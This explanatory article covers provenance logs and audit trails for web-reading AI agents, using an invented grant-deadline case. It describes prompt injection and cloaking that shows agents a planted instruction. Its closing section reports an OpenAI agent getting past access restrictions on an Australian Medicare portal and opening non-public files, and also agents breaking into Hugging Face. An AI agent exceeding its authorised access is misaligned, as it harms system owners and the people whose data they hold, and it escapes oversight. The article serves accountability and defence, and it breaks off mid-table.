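# Provenance Logs and Audit Trails for AI Agents That Rely on External Sources

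## What a provenance log is

A provenance log is a record of what an AI agent read while it worked and how that reading led to what it wrote or did. An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools, such as search and a browser, to complete a task. People use agents to answer questions, compile reports and take actions based on external sources, which are pages, files, messages and database results that reach the agent from outside its own instructions. Often only the agent reads these sources. If the answer turns out to be wrong, the person who relied on it needs to know which source the error came from, what that source contained at the time and how the agent interpreted it, and the answer alone rarely provides this information.

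### How a research agent works

A language model cannot open a web page by itself. It produces text, and the scaffold, the ordinary software around the model, scans that text for requests. When the model requests a search, the scaffold runs it and adds the results to the context, which is all the text available to the model when it produces its next step. The model then makes another request or, once it has enough information, answers. Everything that reaches the model from outside during a run passes through the scaffold, so the scaffold is the obvious place to keep a record. However, if the provider, the company that supplies the model, also runs the search on its own servers, then the deployer, the organisation using the agent, receives only what the provider passes on.

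*Deep Research* (2025), a survey of research agents, splits their work into planning, developing questions, exploring the web and writing the report. Exploring the web involves smaller steps that matter for the log. The web search tool from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has separate operations for searching and for fetching pages. A search returns titles, addresses and snippets (short extracts) from an index of the web that Amazon maintains, so a model can answer from a snippet without opening the page. If the first results fall short, it can reword the query and search again. OpenAI's developer guide *Web search* lists three kinds of action that its tool can report: a search, the opening of a page and a search within a page. The answer comes with citations, each with a page's address and title. Developers can also request the complete list of addresses that the model consulted, which is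 often longer than the list of citations.

Bigger systems divide the work among several agents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that plans the research and hands parts of it to subagents. The subagents search in parallel, each with its own context, and send back condensed findings. The lead agent decides whether it needs more and combines what it has. After the research ends, a separate citation agent goes through the documents and the report to find where citations belong. So the agent that wrote a sentence may have worked from a summary of a page, and the citation may come from a component that had no part in writing the sentence. The citation can still be good, but it shows only which page the system attached to the sentence, and readers will usually take it to show where the sentence came from.

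### The wrong grant deadline

In an invented case, an applicant asks an agent for the closing date of a research grant. The agent runs two searches, gets 20 snippets in total, and opens five of the pages they came from. Page A is the funder's own page, B is a notice on a university's website, C is a forum thread, D is the funder's call from last year, and E is a news item. The agent answers "30 June" and cites A and B. The current closing date is 13 June, and the applicant misses it.

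The run looks normal. It made seven tool calls, two searches and five page openings, which is within the 3 to 10 that Anthropic instructs its own research agents to make for simple fact-finding.

### Log, trace, provenance and audit trail

Several kinds of record could survive from that run, and the words for them overlap in everyday use.

The simplest kind of record is a log. NIST, the US standards institute, defines a log as a record of events in an organisation's systems and networks. A typical entry from the grant run would be a single line with a time, the word "fetch" and the address of page A. An engineer could learn from it that the scaffold requested the page at 14:02, but not what the page contained.

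A trace is the time-ordered record of one agent run, including its prompts, tool calls, tool results and outputs. The term comes from software engineering. *Traces*, a page in the documentation for the software-monitoring project OpenTelemetry, defines a trace as the path of a request through an application. Each unit of work along that path has a start time, an end time and an identifier it shares with the others. The trace of the grant run would hold the applicant's question, both queries, the 20 snippets, the text of the five pages in the order they arrived, and the answer. When users complained that Anthropic's agents missed obvious information, its engineers could not tell whether the cause was bad queries, poor sources or failing tools until they added full tracing.

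Provenance is the set of recorded links that show what an output came from, by which steps and through whom, much as W3C's *PROV-Overview* (2013), the web's standard on the subject, uses the word. In the grant case, a piece of provenance would be the statement that "30 June" in the answer comes from the second paragraph of page A. A trace does not contain that statement. It may show that the agent opened the news item last, just before it answered, but that order does not establish that the answer depended on the news item. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on the subject, bases its whole scheme on this distinction between traces and provenance. A reader also cannot reconstruct a run from provenance links alone, because one agent might go straight to the funder's page and another might reach it through the forum, and both could end with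 the same link between page and claim.

A provenance log combines the two. It is a trace that also records each source's identity, content and circumstances, and its links to the output. For page A, it would hold the address, the time the agent read the page, a snapshot (a stored copy of the page as received) and a link from the date in the answer to the passage that contains that date.

Some of those parts are more reliable than others. The scaffold can record mechanically that the agent opened page A, but a person or another model has to judge afterwards whether the page's text supports the claim. A citation that the agent writes itself is a self-report, and Wang and colleagues rank it as the weakest kind of link because a model may cite a passage it did not use. A provenance log that mixed these kinds of records without labelling them would look more reliable than it is.

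To be an audit trail, a record must be open to checking by someone other than its author and protected against later change. NIST's *audit trail* entry covers the first condition, describing a chronological record sufficient for a reader to reconstruct a sequence of events from inception to result. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) makes the second explicit by requiring the record to be tamper-evident. Suppose the applicant complains, and the deployer produces a provenance log that its own staff could have edited the night before. Even if every line is accurate, the log is an audit trail only if the applicant or a regulator can detect an edit.

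An audit trail can also record information about the model rather than its sources. Ojewale and colleagues focus mainly on the model's lifecycle. In one of their scenarios, a bank's assistant steers a customer to a mortgage that the bank's underwriters later find unsuitable. To investigate, the bank needs to know which version of the model was live, which prompt templates and settings it ran with, and who approved the release. These facts are often scattered across configuration files and email threads. Such a trail would show the grant applicant which model produced the answer and who authorised its use, but it would include the text of page A only if someone had chosen to store it.

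### Where the idea came from

The questions are older than language models. In 1990 Wang and Madnick, in *A Polygen Model for Heterogeneous Database Systems*, considered users who draw on several databases at once and want to know where a piece of data came from and which intermediate sources it passed through. *Provenance Traces* (2008) places their work among the early attempts to define provenance for database queries. It lists lineage next, which identifies the source data relevant to a given part of a result, followed by studies of databases that people update by hand and of scientific workflows. Buneman and Tan, in *Why and Where*, used the term data provenance for the origin of a piece of data and the route by which it got into a database. They tied it to whether scientific data are accurate and up to date, the two respects in which the grant deadline fails.

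A database query, however, is an explicit rule, so a program can work out which source rows produced each result row. A language model has no such rule, so the links between sources and output have to come from records kept during the run or from comparing texts afterward.

Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, brought record-keeping to agents as a question of governance. Their concern was that agents remove people from the loop, so that a system can take several consequential actions in quick succession before anyone notices. Regulators, deployers and the public would then need what the paper calls visibility, which is information about who uses AI agents, and where, why and how. The paper assesses three ways to get it:

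- An agent identifier marks an output or a request as the work of an agent, possibly of one particular agent. It could be as simple as a header on the request that reaches the funder's web server. It can also point to an "agent card" with details of the underlying system, its user and its deployer.
- Real-time monitoring analyses what an agent does as it does it, and flags or blocks problems. It does not require anyone to store a record.
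- Activity logs keep certain inputs and outputs of the agent, so that investigators can work out after an incident what happened and who was responsible.

Of the three measures, only the logs could still help in July in the grant case. An identifier would show the funder only that an agent had visited. Monitoring catches only problems that someone can recognise at the time, and "30 June" looks like any other date.

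What an activity log contains depends partly on who keeps it. The deployer can in principle see all of the agent's inputs and outputs, though it may choose not to store them, while a tool provider sees only the traffic with its own service. Chan and colleagues also leave open how detailed the log should be, which could range from occasional summaries to a complete record of behaviour. They write that more detail is more useful, but that it costs the deployer more, takes more expertise to analyse and exposes more about users. They presented these as options that needed further study and did not call for immediate adoption. Their activity logs link an agent's behaviour to the people behind it. A provenance log must also link each sentence the agent writes to a passage in a source, so it needs more detail about sources than many activity logs would hold.

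### Six explanations for one wrong date

At least six different things could have gone wrong for the grant applicant.

1. Page A or page B was wrong when the agent read it. Someone at the funder typed 30 for 13, or the university copied the date from an old notice.
2. The agent misread the page. Page A gave 13 June as the closing date and 30 June as the date for referees' letters, and the agent took the date for the letters.
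3. The page changed afterwards. The funder had announced 30 June and brought the deadline forward after the agent's visit, so the answer was right on the day.
4. The date came from an uncited page or snippet. Last year's call, page D, closed on 30 June, or one of the fifteen results that the agent never opened had an old date in its extract.
5. A page carried a prompt injection, which is text in a source that the agent treats as an instruction. Somebody had posted a line in the forum thread, page C, that directed AI agents to give 30 June.
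6. The date came from the model's training. The model had learned 30 June from the calls of earlier years and wrote it down from there, and a later step attached A and B because both pages are about the right grant.

The last of these is possible in a system like the one Anthropic describes, which has a separate citation step, though the design doesn't show how often it happens. AWS promises that when search results do not support an answer, its model will tell the user so and will not fill the gap from training data. This is a vendor's description of intended behaviour, but it suggests that engineers regard gap-filling as a real possibility. The explanations can also combine. For example, page A may have been wrong, and the agent may have taken the date from last year's call instead.

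In every one of these cases, the applicant has a date and two links, and would naturally follow the links next. If page A now shows 13 June, it may have always shown that date and the agent misread it, the page may have changed after the agent's visit, or the funder may have corrected an error. The other three explanations also remain possible, because in those the content of page A never mattered. If page A still shows 30 June, an error on the page is by far the most likely fault in the sources, but the agent may still have found the date elsewhere and cited page A because it showed the same date. Checking page B leaves the same doubts.

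Asking the agent for its reasons does not help much either. Wang and colleagues point out that a stated rationale is more text from the model, not an observation of the computation behind the answer. A second run does not recreate the first. Anthropic reports that its agents take different paths from identical starting points, and the pages may have changed since the first run.

It matters to the applicant which explanation is true, because each calls for a different fix. If the funder made a typing error, it can correct its page. The deployer can make the agent quote the line that contains a date, which would catch a misreading and probably a date from memory, but not the funder's typing error. A planted instruction is a security problem, and other people's agents may be reading the same thread. If the funder moved the deadline, the agent made no mistake, and the remedy is to check the deadline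 again before submitting.

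## Identifying a source and keeping what it said

Suppose the applicant complains in July and, for page A, the deployer's log holds only the address. Someone at the deployer opens the link and finds the date 13 June. That shows what the funder's server sends to a browser in their office in July, but the agent read the page from a data centre in May and may have received something else.

### The place, the document and the text

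A web address can refer to a place, a document or a text. The place is a location on the funder's server, where the funder can put any content. The document is the work a reader has in mind, here the funder's call for this year's grant, which may exist in several versions and at several addresses. The text is the string of characters this agent received at 14:02 on 4 May. The distinction doesn't matter if the page never changes. But the applicant's complaint is about the text, which a log that stores only the address does not preserve.

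If the funder rebuilds its website, the old address may return an error, though the document has probably only moved. *Perma* (Zittrain, Albert and Lessig, 2014) describes such a move by the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which left the United Nations website for its own in 2001. Afterwards, the old links to individual documents all led to the tribunal's front page, so readers had to search for each document again. Even if a reader finds the document, the original text may be gone, because the owner may have revised it during the move.

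When the owner edits a page, the text changes but the address still works, and most people would call it the same document. A 2009 US Supreme Court opinion relied on the Corporation for Public Broadcasting's website for a count of stations. The Corporation updates the count without dating the change, so a reader who finds a different number there cannot tell whether the page has changed since the opinion. The grant applicant has the same problem.

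A page can also show different text to different readers at the same moment. The university that publishes page B might show its own staff an earlier, internal deadline and show everyone else the funder's deadline. Even the exact time of the visit is then not enough to identify the text a reader saw. A site can also show AI agents a version that no one who opens the link in a browser will see.

### How often pages vanish or change

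Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* (2024) sampled just under a million pages from Common Crawl, an archive that periodically copies large parts of the web, with about 90,000 pages from each year from 2013 to 2023. In October 2023, a quarter of the pages were gone. The share was 38% for pages from 2013, about a fifth for those from 2021 and 8% for those from 2023. In most cases the website still worked and only the page was missing.

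Posts on social media can disappear sooner. Pew also followed nearly 5 million tweets from the spring of 2023, and by mid-June 18% were no longer publicly visible. Half of the removed tweets had gone within six days. Some 6% of all the tweets disappeared and later came back, so content behind a failed link may return. If the forum thread on page C is at all like these tweets, a deployer that waits for a complaint before copying it may be too late.

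These estimates understate the wider problem. Pew counted a page as gone only if it returned one of nine error codes, and it did not study pages that had changed. Zittrain and his co-authors did look for changes, and they distinguish two failures. Link rot means the address no longer returns anything. Reference rot, also called content drift, means the address still works but the cited information has changed or is gone.

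In June 2013, researchers collected all 555 links in Supreme Court opinions since 1996. An automatic check found that 353 of them, or 64%, returned a page. Research assistants opened those 353 pages and compared each with the court's footnote. Only 277 still had the cited material, about half of the original 555. The automatic check alone would have put the failure rate at 36% instead of about 50%.

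Most of the 76 misleading pages had not been edited. Thirty-two redirected the reader elsewhere, 29 displayed an error message although the server had reported success, and the assistants marked only five as updated. They may have missed some edits because they could compare each page only with the footnote, not with a copy of the original page. They would have noticed a changed closing date if the footnote gave the date, but not a new eligibility rule further down the page. Courts also cite many reports and articles that nobody has reason to revise, whereas people do change deadlines.

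The same paper reports that more than 70% of the links in three Harvard law journals had failed. That is probably too high, because the hand-checked sample appears to contain a larger share of error pages than the journals' links as a whole. Multiplying the share of links that returned a page by the share of those pages that held the cited material gives the proportion of links that still worked, which implies a failure rate of roughly 55 to 62%.

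### Pages that differ by reader

A user's location affects which sources an agent finds. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a guide for developers, lists settings for the user's city, region, country and time zone, and Google lets developers tailor results to the user's coordinates. Two users in different countries could put the same question to the same agent and receive different search snippets.

Access rights also affect what an agent receives from a source. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists information behind a paywall as a possible cause of agent failure. If page E, the news item, is for subscribers, the agent may have received only the first two sentences and a request to subscribe. An applicant with a subscription would later open the same link, find the right date in the fifth paragraph and conclude that the agent had overlooked it.

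*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes that an agent should have the same access as the person it works for, "no more, no less", so that a subscriber's agent could read what the subscriber can. Agents would declare whom they represent, at what scale and for what purpose. If websites adopted this, paywalls would stop fewer agents, but the text of a page would depend more often on whose agent had requested it. A log would therefore need to include the agent's declaration so that readers could interpret a snapshot of the page.

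Some sites deliberately send certain visitors a different version of a page, which is called cloaking. *A Whole New World* (2025) lists three common ways for a server to choose the version: the name the visitor's software reports, the visitor's network address, and whether the software runs the page's scripts. It also describes how an attacker could use cloaking to show AI agents a page containing a prompt injection while people see an ordinary one. The paper is evidence that this attack is possible, but not of how many sites use it.

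In the grant case, cloaking would make the fifth explanation, a planted instruction in the forum thread, almost impossible to confirm from outside. The applicant, the funder and the deployer's staff could all open page C and find a harmless discussion. Another agent might be shown the hidden version, but the site could have removed it by then. A copy of what the first agent received would show whether the thread contained the instruction. The agent identifiers that Chan and colleagues discuss have a drawback here, because a header that identifies visitors as agents also helps a dishonest site choose its targets.

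A difference between the two versions does not by itself prove an attack. A site might send agents a plain version without menus and pictures, or block them to reduce traffic. The log can show that the texts differ, but a person has to read both to judge whether the difference suggests an attack.

### What to record about each source

The table sets out an entry for page A, with invented values.

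| Field | Entry for page A | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Requested address | The link from the first search | What the agent asked for |
| Final address | This year's call, after one redirect | Which place supplied the text |
| Time | 4 May, 14:02:07 UTC | Whether the visit came before or after a known edit |
| Response status | 200, the code for success | Whether the server reported an error |
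| Publisher | The funder | Who is responsible for the content and can correct it |
| Document identifier or version | Call 2026-1, second version | Whether this is the current call, and which revision |
| Hash of the raw file | Fingerprint of the file as the server sent it | Whether a copy that turns up later is the same file |
| Hash of the extracted text | Fingerprint of the text taken from that file | Whether a later copy has the same wording |
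| Extraction software | Name, version and settings | How the file became text, so that others can repeat the step |
| Part cut off | Everything after character 20,000 | Whether the relevant passage reached the model at all |
| Snapshot | The raw file and the text | What the page contained at that visit |

Several of these fields, including the status code, are easy to misread. A status of 200 shows only that the server sent something, which may be an error message, as with the 29 in the Supreme Court sample. Provider-run tools add a second status code that can mislead in the same way. When a search or page request fails, Anthropic's interface still returns 200 to the deployer and puts the error inside the response, so a scaffold that logs only the status code would record a failed visit as a successful one.

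An agent may receive a copy of a page that is older than the version live at the time of its request. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, the guide to a tool that opens a given page, warns that the tool stores copies and may return one older than the live page. Later versions of the tool have a setting to bypass the stored copy. OpenAI offers a search mode that uses only stored and indexed pages. A run on 4 May could return the funder's page as it stood in April, so a log should record whether the text came directly from the funder's server or from a provider's store.

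The publisher does not always own the web address, and the owner can change. A 2011 Supreme Court opinion cited a website whose address somebody later used to post a comment on the citation. An identifier such as a DOI, the permanent code that publishers give to articles, stays the same when the address changes. It may cover several versions, though, so the log needs a separate entry for the version. In the grant example, the call number distinguishes page A from page D, which is last year's call and probably has almost identical wording.

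Extraction, the step in which software reduces a web page or PDF to plain text, can introduce errors that look like the agent's. Suppose page A gave its dates in a table, with "Applications" beside 13 June and "Referees' letters" beside 30 June. If the extraction software printed both labels first and then both dates, the model received two dates without clear labels. Someone can see this by comparing the raw file with the extracted text, but with only the raw file they would blame the model. Anthropic's fetch tool also does not run a page's scripts, so if the funder's site uses a script to load the deadline, the agent receives text with no date, although visitors see one in their browsers.

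Cuts for length matter for the same reason. Developers can limit how much of a page Anthropic's tool passes to the model, and OpenAI limits how much search content it returns unless the developer removes the limit. Newer versions of Anthropic's tools also let the model write code that filters results or pages before they enter its context. The text the model saw can then be very different from the file the tool retrieved, so a log should include both. Ezell and his co-authors describe a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because its scaffold did not show it all the error messages.

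### What a hash can and cannot do

A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from data. With SHA-256, a widely used method, the hash is 64 characters long whether the data are one sentence or a whole film. Changing "30 June" to "13 June" in the data produces a very different hash. Nobody has published two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so matching hashes are very strong evidence that two files are identical.

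A hash in the log lets a deployer verify a copy that someone else kept. If the funder finds the May version of page A in a backup, the deployer can compute that copy's hash and compare it with the logged one. A match shows that the copy is the file the agent received, without anyone having to trust the funder.

If no copy survives, the hash is of little use, because no one can reconstruct the page from its 64 characters. At most, an investigator can use it to test a guess about the earlier text. Suppose page A has not changed since May, except perhaps in its date. The investigator could replace 13 June with 30 June in the current text and hash the result. If the hash matches the one in the log, the page gave 30 June in May. The test fails if any other character has changed, so logs should not be designed to rely on it.

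A hash mismatch reveals very little, because many pages contain an advertisement, a visitor count or a security code that changes at every visit, and any such change alters the hash of the raw file. Two visits to page A a second apart could produce different hashes even if the page showed the same deadline both times. The hash of the extracted text is more stable if the extraction software drops such material, but an update to that software can alter the spacing and therefore the hash, so the log entry should include the software's version. A hash in the log also proves nothing if the same person can rewrite both the log and the file, a problem that hash chains address.

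### Snapshots and web archives

Only a snapshot can show, months later, which closing date was on page A. It takes up storage and may contain personal data, but the other fields can't replace it, because they mostly help people find, date or check a copy.

Snapshots of web pages are usually stored in WARC (Web ARChive) files, an international standard format that many libraries and web archives use. A WARC file holds a series of records, including the request the software sent and the server's response, with its headers and content as they arrived. Each record has a time, and a response record also has the address and can include a hash. A separate record can hold a converted version, such as the extracted text, with a reference to the original. Another type of record is used when a page is the same as at an earlier visit, so that it isn't stored twice. A standard field can mark a record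 as incomplete. A WARC file can therefore hold most of the information in the table above, but it has no place for the link from a passage to a sentence in the agent's answer.

If a log contains only the deployer's own snapshots, the applicant still has to trust the deployer. An outside archive can help. Perma.cc, which Harvard's Library Innovation Lab developed for legal citations, saves a page at an author's request and returns a permanent link. Its founders worried that such a service could close, so they planned to have libraries around the world store copies and help run it. A scaffold could use a service like this to save each page the agent cites.

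The archiving service would fetch the page itself, a few seconds or minutes after the agent, from another network address and without the user's login. If the page shows every visitor the same text, the service's copy will normally match what the agent received, and the applicant can confirm this independently by comparing the hash of that text with the one in the log. But a cloaked page, which shows different text to different visitors, may well give the service the harmless version. The archived copy would then make it look as if the site had not misled the agent.

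Public archives that copy the web on their own schedule leave larger gaps between copies. If such an archive captured page A on 20 April and 2 June, and both copies show 30 June, the page most likely showed 30 June when the agent visited on 4 May. If the first copy shows 30 June and the second shows 13 June, the page changed at some point in those six weeks, and the copies don't show whether it changed before or after the agent's visit.

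### What provider-run search tools return

A deployer can fill in the whole table only if its own scaffold fetches the pages. When the provider runs the search, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google return different information.

The biggest gap is the text of the source pages. OpenAI's sample response to a text search contains the query, the address and title of a cited page and the position of the citation in the answer, but none of the page's text. The guide describes a way to inspect raw results only for image searches. Anthropic's search tool returns the content of each result in encrypted form. The deployer sends the encrypted block back with the next request, and Anthropic's servers decrypt it so that the model can use it again. The deployer can store the block as evidence but cannot read it. Of the page's text, the deployer can read only the extract of up to 150 characters that comes with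 each citation. That is enough for a closing date and its label, but it might leave out the date for referees' letters on the next line.

Anthropic's fetch tool is more useful for a log. It returns the readable text of a page, or the PDF file itself, with the time of retrieval. If the developer turns citations on, they give the position of the cited passage within that text. Google's 2025 reference page *GroundingMetadata* lists fields for the search queries, the supporting references and what it calls grounding supports. In Google's sample response, each grounding support links a segment of the model's answer to one or more references meant to support it, but does not show what those pages contained.

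Pages that the model consulted but did not cite are easier to obtain. OpenAI provides its full list of addresses only on request, and not at all through the older Chat Completions interface. Some entries are live feeds for sport, weather or finance, which carry a label such as "oai-weather". Anthropic's search tool returns by default the address and title of every result, cited or not, and the date the site was last updated. Developers can choose to omit results that the model's own code has already filtered, which shortens responses but makes the log less complete. Google's field list includes supporting references but no separate list of pages the model consulted without citing.

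How long a link lasts depends partly on which provider supplied it. OpenAI and Anthropic give direct page addresses, so their links decay at the rates that Pew and others have measured. The links in Google's sample go through a Google address and have only the publisher's domain name as a title. Such a link stops working if Google removes the redirect or the publisher removes the page, and the domain name alone would not be enough to find the right page on a funder's website again. A deployer should not count on being able to open these links months later.

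Contracts may also limit what a deployer can keep. An April 2024 version of Google's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* barred customers from storing, caching or analysing search-based answers, with narrow exceptions. Customers could store an answer's text for 30 days to test how it was displayed, or for up to six months in a user's chat history, but without the web addresses in either case. A deployer could therefore have kept the "30 June" sentence but not the links needed to check it. Those terms covered preview products and are more than two years old, but in its current guide Google still tells app developers to comply with separate usage requirements. Terms can also depend on the seller. In Microsoft's Azure cloud, OpenAI's search tool runs on Bing, under Microsoft's own Bing terms.

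OpenAI and Anthropic both require visible citations when an application shows search results to users. This requirement does not settle how long a deployer may keep the results, though Anthropic's design at least relies on developers keeping the encrypted blocks between requests.

In the grant case, a deployer using Anthropic's two tools could keep readable copies of the five pages the agent opened. It could then check whether page A had the wrong date or the agent misread the page. Of the 20 snippets, it could read only any extracts the agent cited, so it could not rule out that the date came from one of the fifteen results the agent never opened. With OpenAI's search tool, the deployer would have the addresses but no text.

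A deployer that needs the full text can have its own scaffold search for and fetch pages, but it then has more software to maintain. A simpler option is to copy every listed page as soon as the run ends. Those copies would reveal most later edits, but they come from a second visit by different software. The log should label a copy of page A as the deployer's own, made at 14:09, and not as the text the agent received at 14:02.

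## Recording the circumstances in which a source was read

Even a perfect copy of page A may not be enough to explain the agent's answer. Suppose the page gives 13 June as the deadline for applications and 30 June for referees' letters, and the agent answered 30 June. That was wrong if the applicant asked for the closing date, but arguably right if the applicant asked when all the documents had to be in. Telling these cases apart requires the wording of the request, which is not on page A.

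### Why one page can lead to different answers

Ezell and colleagues group the causes of agent incidents into features of the system, conditions of the particular run, and errors in how the agent observes, understands or decides. A log can record the first two directly, but an investigator usually has to infer the errors, and can do that only after ruling out the other causes.

The log should record the user's request word for word, along with the account or role that sent it. Some requests are more open to interpretation than others, as "a concise summary" is compared with "a three-sentence summary." If a program, such as a weekly job that checks deadlines, set the task, the log should name the program and the person responsible for it.

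The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a developer places before every request. In September 2024 Anthropic changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's system prompt so that the model would no longer call reported events unverified merely because they came after its training data ended. Given the same news page, the model could have expressed doubt before that change and answered plainly after it. In the grant case, an instruction to reply with a single date would prevent the agent from mentioning the referees' letters. The log can identify the system prompt by version number alone only if the deployer keeps the text of every version.

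The model can change too. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it overly agreeable. The company said that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to cause the problem. An applicant who wrote "it's 30 June, isn't it?" might be corrected by one version of a model and agreed with by the next. The log therefore needs to record the exact version that answered, which the product name often does not identify.

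The search query and each result's rank show how the agent found a page. If the agent put last year's date in its query, a search engine that was working properly might rank last year's call (page D) first and the current call ninth, and the fault would lie in the query. The log should also record failed requests. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer-support agent that gives generic advice whenever a limit on requests stops it from reading the customer's order history. A grant agent that could not open page A might likewise fall back on the university's notice, and if the log listed only successful visits, a reader would think the agent had freely chosen the notice.

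The log needs at least two entries about access. The first is the account the agent used, if any, because the funder might show registered applicants an extension that the public page does not mention. This entry should identify the account but never include the password or key. The second is whether the material was public or restricted, and what permission the agent had at that moment. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine argues for recording the permissions in force when an agent acts, because a written policy does not prove that the agent was working under it.

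A trust label is the scaffold's classification of a source. Some developers train models to give instructions in a system prompt more weight than instructions in a user's message or a web page, and a label can help the model tell these apart. But a single label of "trusted" doesn't show whether the agent should rely on a source's facts, follow its instructions, or both. The funder's page, for example, is the best authority on the deadline, but the agent should not take instructions from it. The log should keep the label the source had during the run, since staff may reclassify the forum thread once they know it caused trouble.

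The last item to record is everything else in the context. If last year's call sits directly above page A, the model may combine the date from last year's call with the grant name from page A. The deployer can store the full prompt for each step, or an ordered list of the stored pieces needed to rebuild it.

### How a statement loses its source

Agents do much of their work from text that they or other agents have written about a source. Three common practices replace the source with this text, and each can reduce page A's two dates to one.

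- **Summarising.** A context has a maximum length. When a run gets long, the scaffold can replace older material with a summary. Page A becomes "funder: documents due by 30 June", and the model writes its answer with only that line in front of it. A log of the final prompt would not contain page A at all.
- **Saved memory.** Some scaffolds keep notes from one run to the next. Suppose the agent looked up last year's call in November and saved "grant closes 30 June". On 4 May the scaffold puts the note at the top of the context, without an address or a date. The log for 4 May may then contain no page that gives 30 June as a closing date, because the source is in the log for November, if the deployer still has it.
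- **Hand-over to a second agent.** A subagent reads page A and reports "everything due 30 June, according to the funder". The lead agent shortens this to "deadline 30 June". It never received the line about applications, so it cannot notice the mistake.

Chan and colleagues count subagents as additional points of failure, since each can malfunction or be attacked independently. They noted in 2024 that there were no methods for determining when an agent had created a subagent. A deployer that controls the scaffold can at least log every subagent the scaffold starts, but it may not know which subagents a provider's system starts on the provider's servers.

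Trust labels can disappear in the same way. If an agent summarizes the forum thread, it restates the thread's claims in its own words, and a second agent may treat them as the first agent's findings. A cautious rule is to give a summary the lowest label of any of its sources. This will sometimes make sound statements look doubtful, but it prevents a stranger's post from seeming more trustworthy after it is summarized. The log should also keep each summary, the text it was made from, the model that wrote it and the identifiers of its sources, so that someone can later connect the steps in a graph.

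### What the OpenTelemetry conventions cover

Deployers can take names for some of these fields from OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI, which are agreed field names that let different tools read each other's traces. The conventions describe a run as a series of spans, which are single units of work such as one call to a model.

The table compares the circumstances above with those conventions. "Opt-in" means that a developer has to switch the recording on.

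| Circumstance | What to keep | In the conventions |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The user's exact words, and who sent them | Words are prompt content: opt-in |
| System prompt | Full text | Prompt content: opt-in |
| Model | Name requested and version that answered | `gen_ai.request.model` and `gen_ai.response.model` |
| Search query | Exact wording | The model's own output: opt-in |
| Rank | Position in the results | A relevance score for each document |
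| Agent | Which agent or subagent read the source | `gen_ai.agent.name` |
| Account and access | Account, permission, public or restricted | Not in the example for retrieved documents |
| Trust label | Label at the time of reading | Not in the example for retrieved documents |
| Rest of the context | Complete prompt at each step | Prompt content: opt-in |

The opt-in rows matter most in practice. Greptime (2026), a database vendor's guide, notes that the standard add-on for OpenAI's software records prompts and answers only if the developer turns this on. One reason is privacy. An early version of the rules, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, made capture optional and required tools that offered it to provide a way to turn it off, partly because users may type in sensitive information. With the default settings, a trace of the grant run could show which model answered,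 how long it took and how much text it processed, but not the applicant's question or any of the text from page A.

OpenTelemetry has a dedicated field for retrieved documents, `gen_ai.retrieval.documents`. In its example, each document has an identifier such as "doc_123" and a score such as 0.95. This would suit a company that searches its own files, where "doc_123" leads to a stored document. It is not enough for a page on the open web, because the example has no address, retrieval time, hash, account or trust label. The field accepts any kind of value, so a deployer can add these, but other tools would not recognise them. If the scaffold fetches pages itself, it can record the address and status code using OpenTelemetry's older conventions for web requests.

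The conventions are also still changing. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* has the status "Development", and it says that tools built on version 1.36.0 or earlier should keep producing the old fields unless the developer chooses the new ones. Two agents in the same organisation could therefore log the same event with different field names. OpenTelemetry's notice *Moved* directs readers to a separate repository for these conventions, where the names in the table may change again. OpenObserve, another monitoring vendor, considers the basic fields for chat ready for everyday use but describes those for agents and groups of agents as still evolving. A deployer should record which version of the conventions its log follows.

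### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent read material on an Australian government website without permission. The company was training and testing an experimental model for internal use, without the full safeguards of its public products, by giving it research questions to answer from published statistics. According to OpenAI's statement, which IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces at length, one task was to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. When the agent had trouble finding the figure, it got past access restrictions on the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal run by the agency Services Australia, and opened non-public files. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI concedes that its models used Australian government sites in ways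 they "were not authorised to".

At least two organisations held records relevant to the case. OpenAI had records of the agent's run, but it found the incident only after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, which prompted it to review earlier runs. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, based on almost 100 pages of emails and messages tabled in parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, in a review that covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, twelve weeks after the access. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff found it about 36 hours later.

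Services Australia also had logs, which its security team was still reviewing on 18 September to check whether the agent had done more than OpenAI's email described. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email. Any traces the visit left on the government's side had not led anyone to it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

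Some accounts date the access to 18 June and others to 19 June. Both can be right, because it took place between four and five in the morning on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in UTC and in California. A more serious difference concerns what the agent obtained. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. In its statement of 28 September, it still reported no access to individual patients' records, but listed credentials among the things retrieved. OpenAI may have found more when it reviewed its records again, or it may have used the word "credentials" more broadly the second time.

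In between, a briefing for the responsible minister on 18 September stated that there was "currently no evidence" of access to credentials. The email had attributed this finding to OpenAI's own review, but the sentence in the briefing, as Information Age quotes it, has no attribution, an omission that agents also make when they hand over information. The agency was examining its own logs that day, so the briefing may have rested on more than the email, but the minister could not have known from that sentence whether it did.

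### Four websites and how the agents reached them

OpenAI's review also found activity on three other Australian sites. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that on 24 September Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said those contacts appeared "entirely normal", with only public information accessed. OpenAI's statement on 28 September gave a more complicated account.

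| Site | What the agents obtained | Access, by OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
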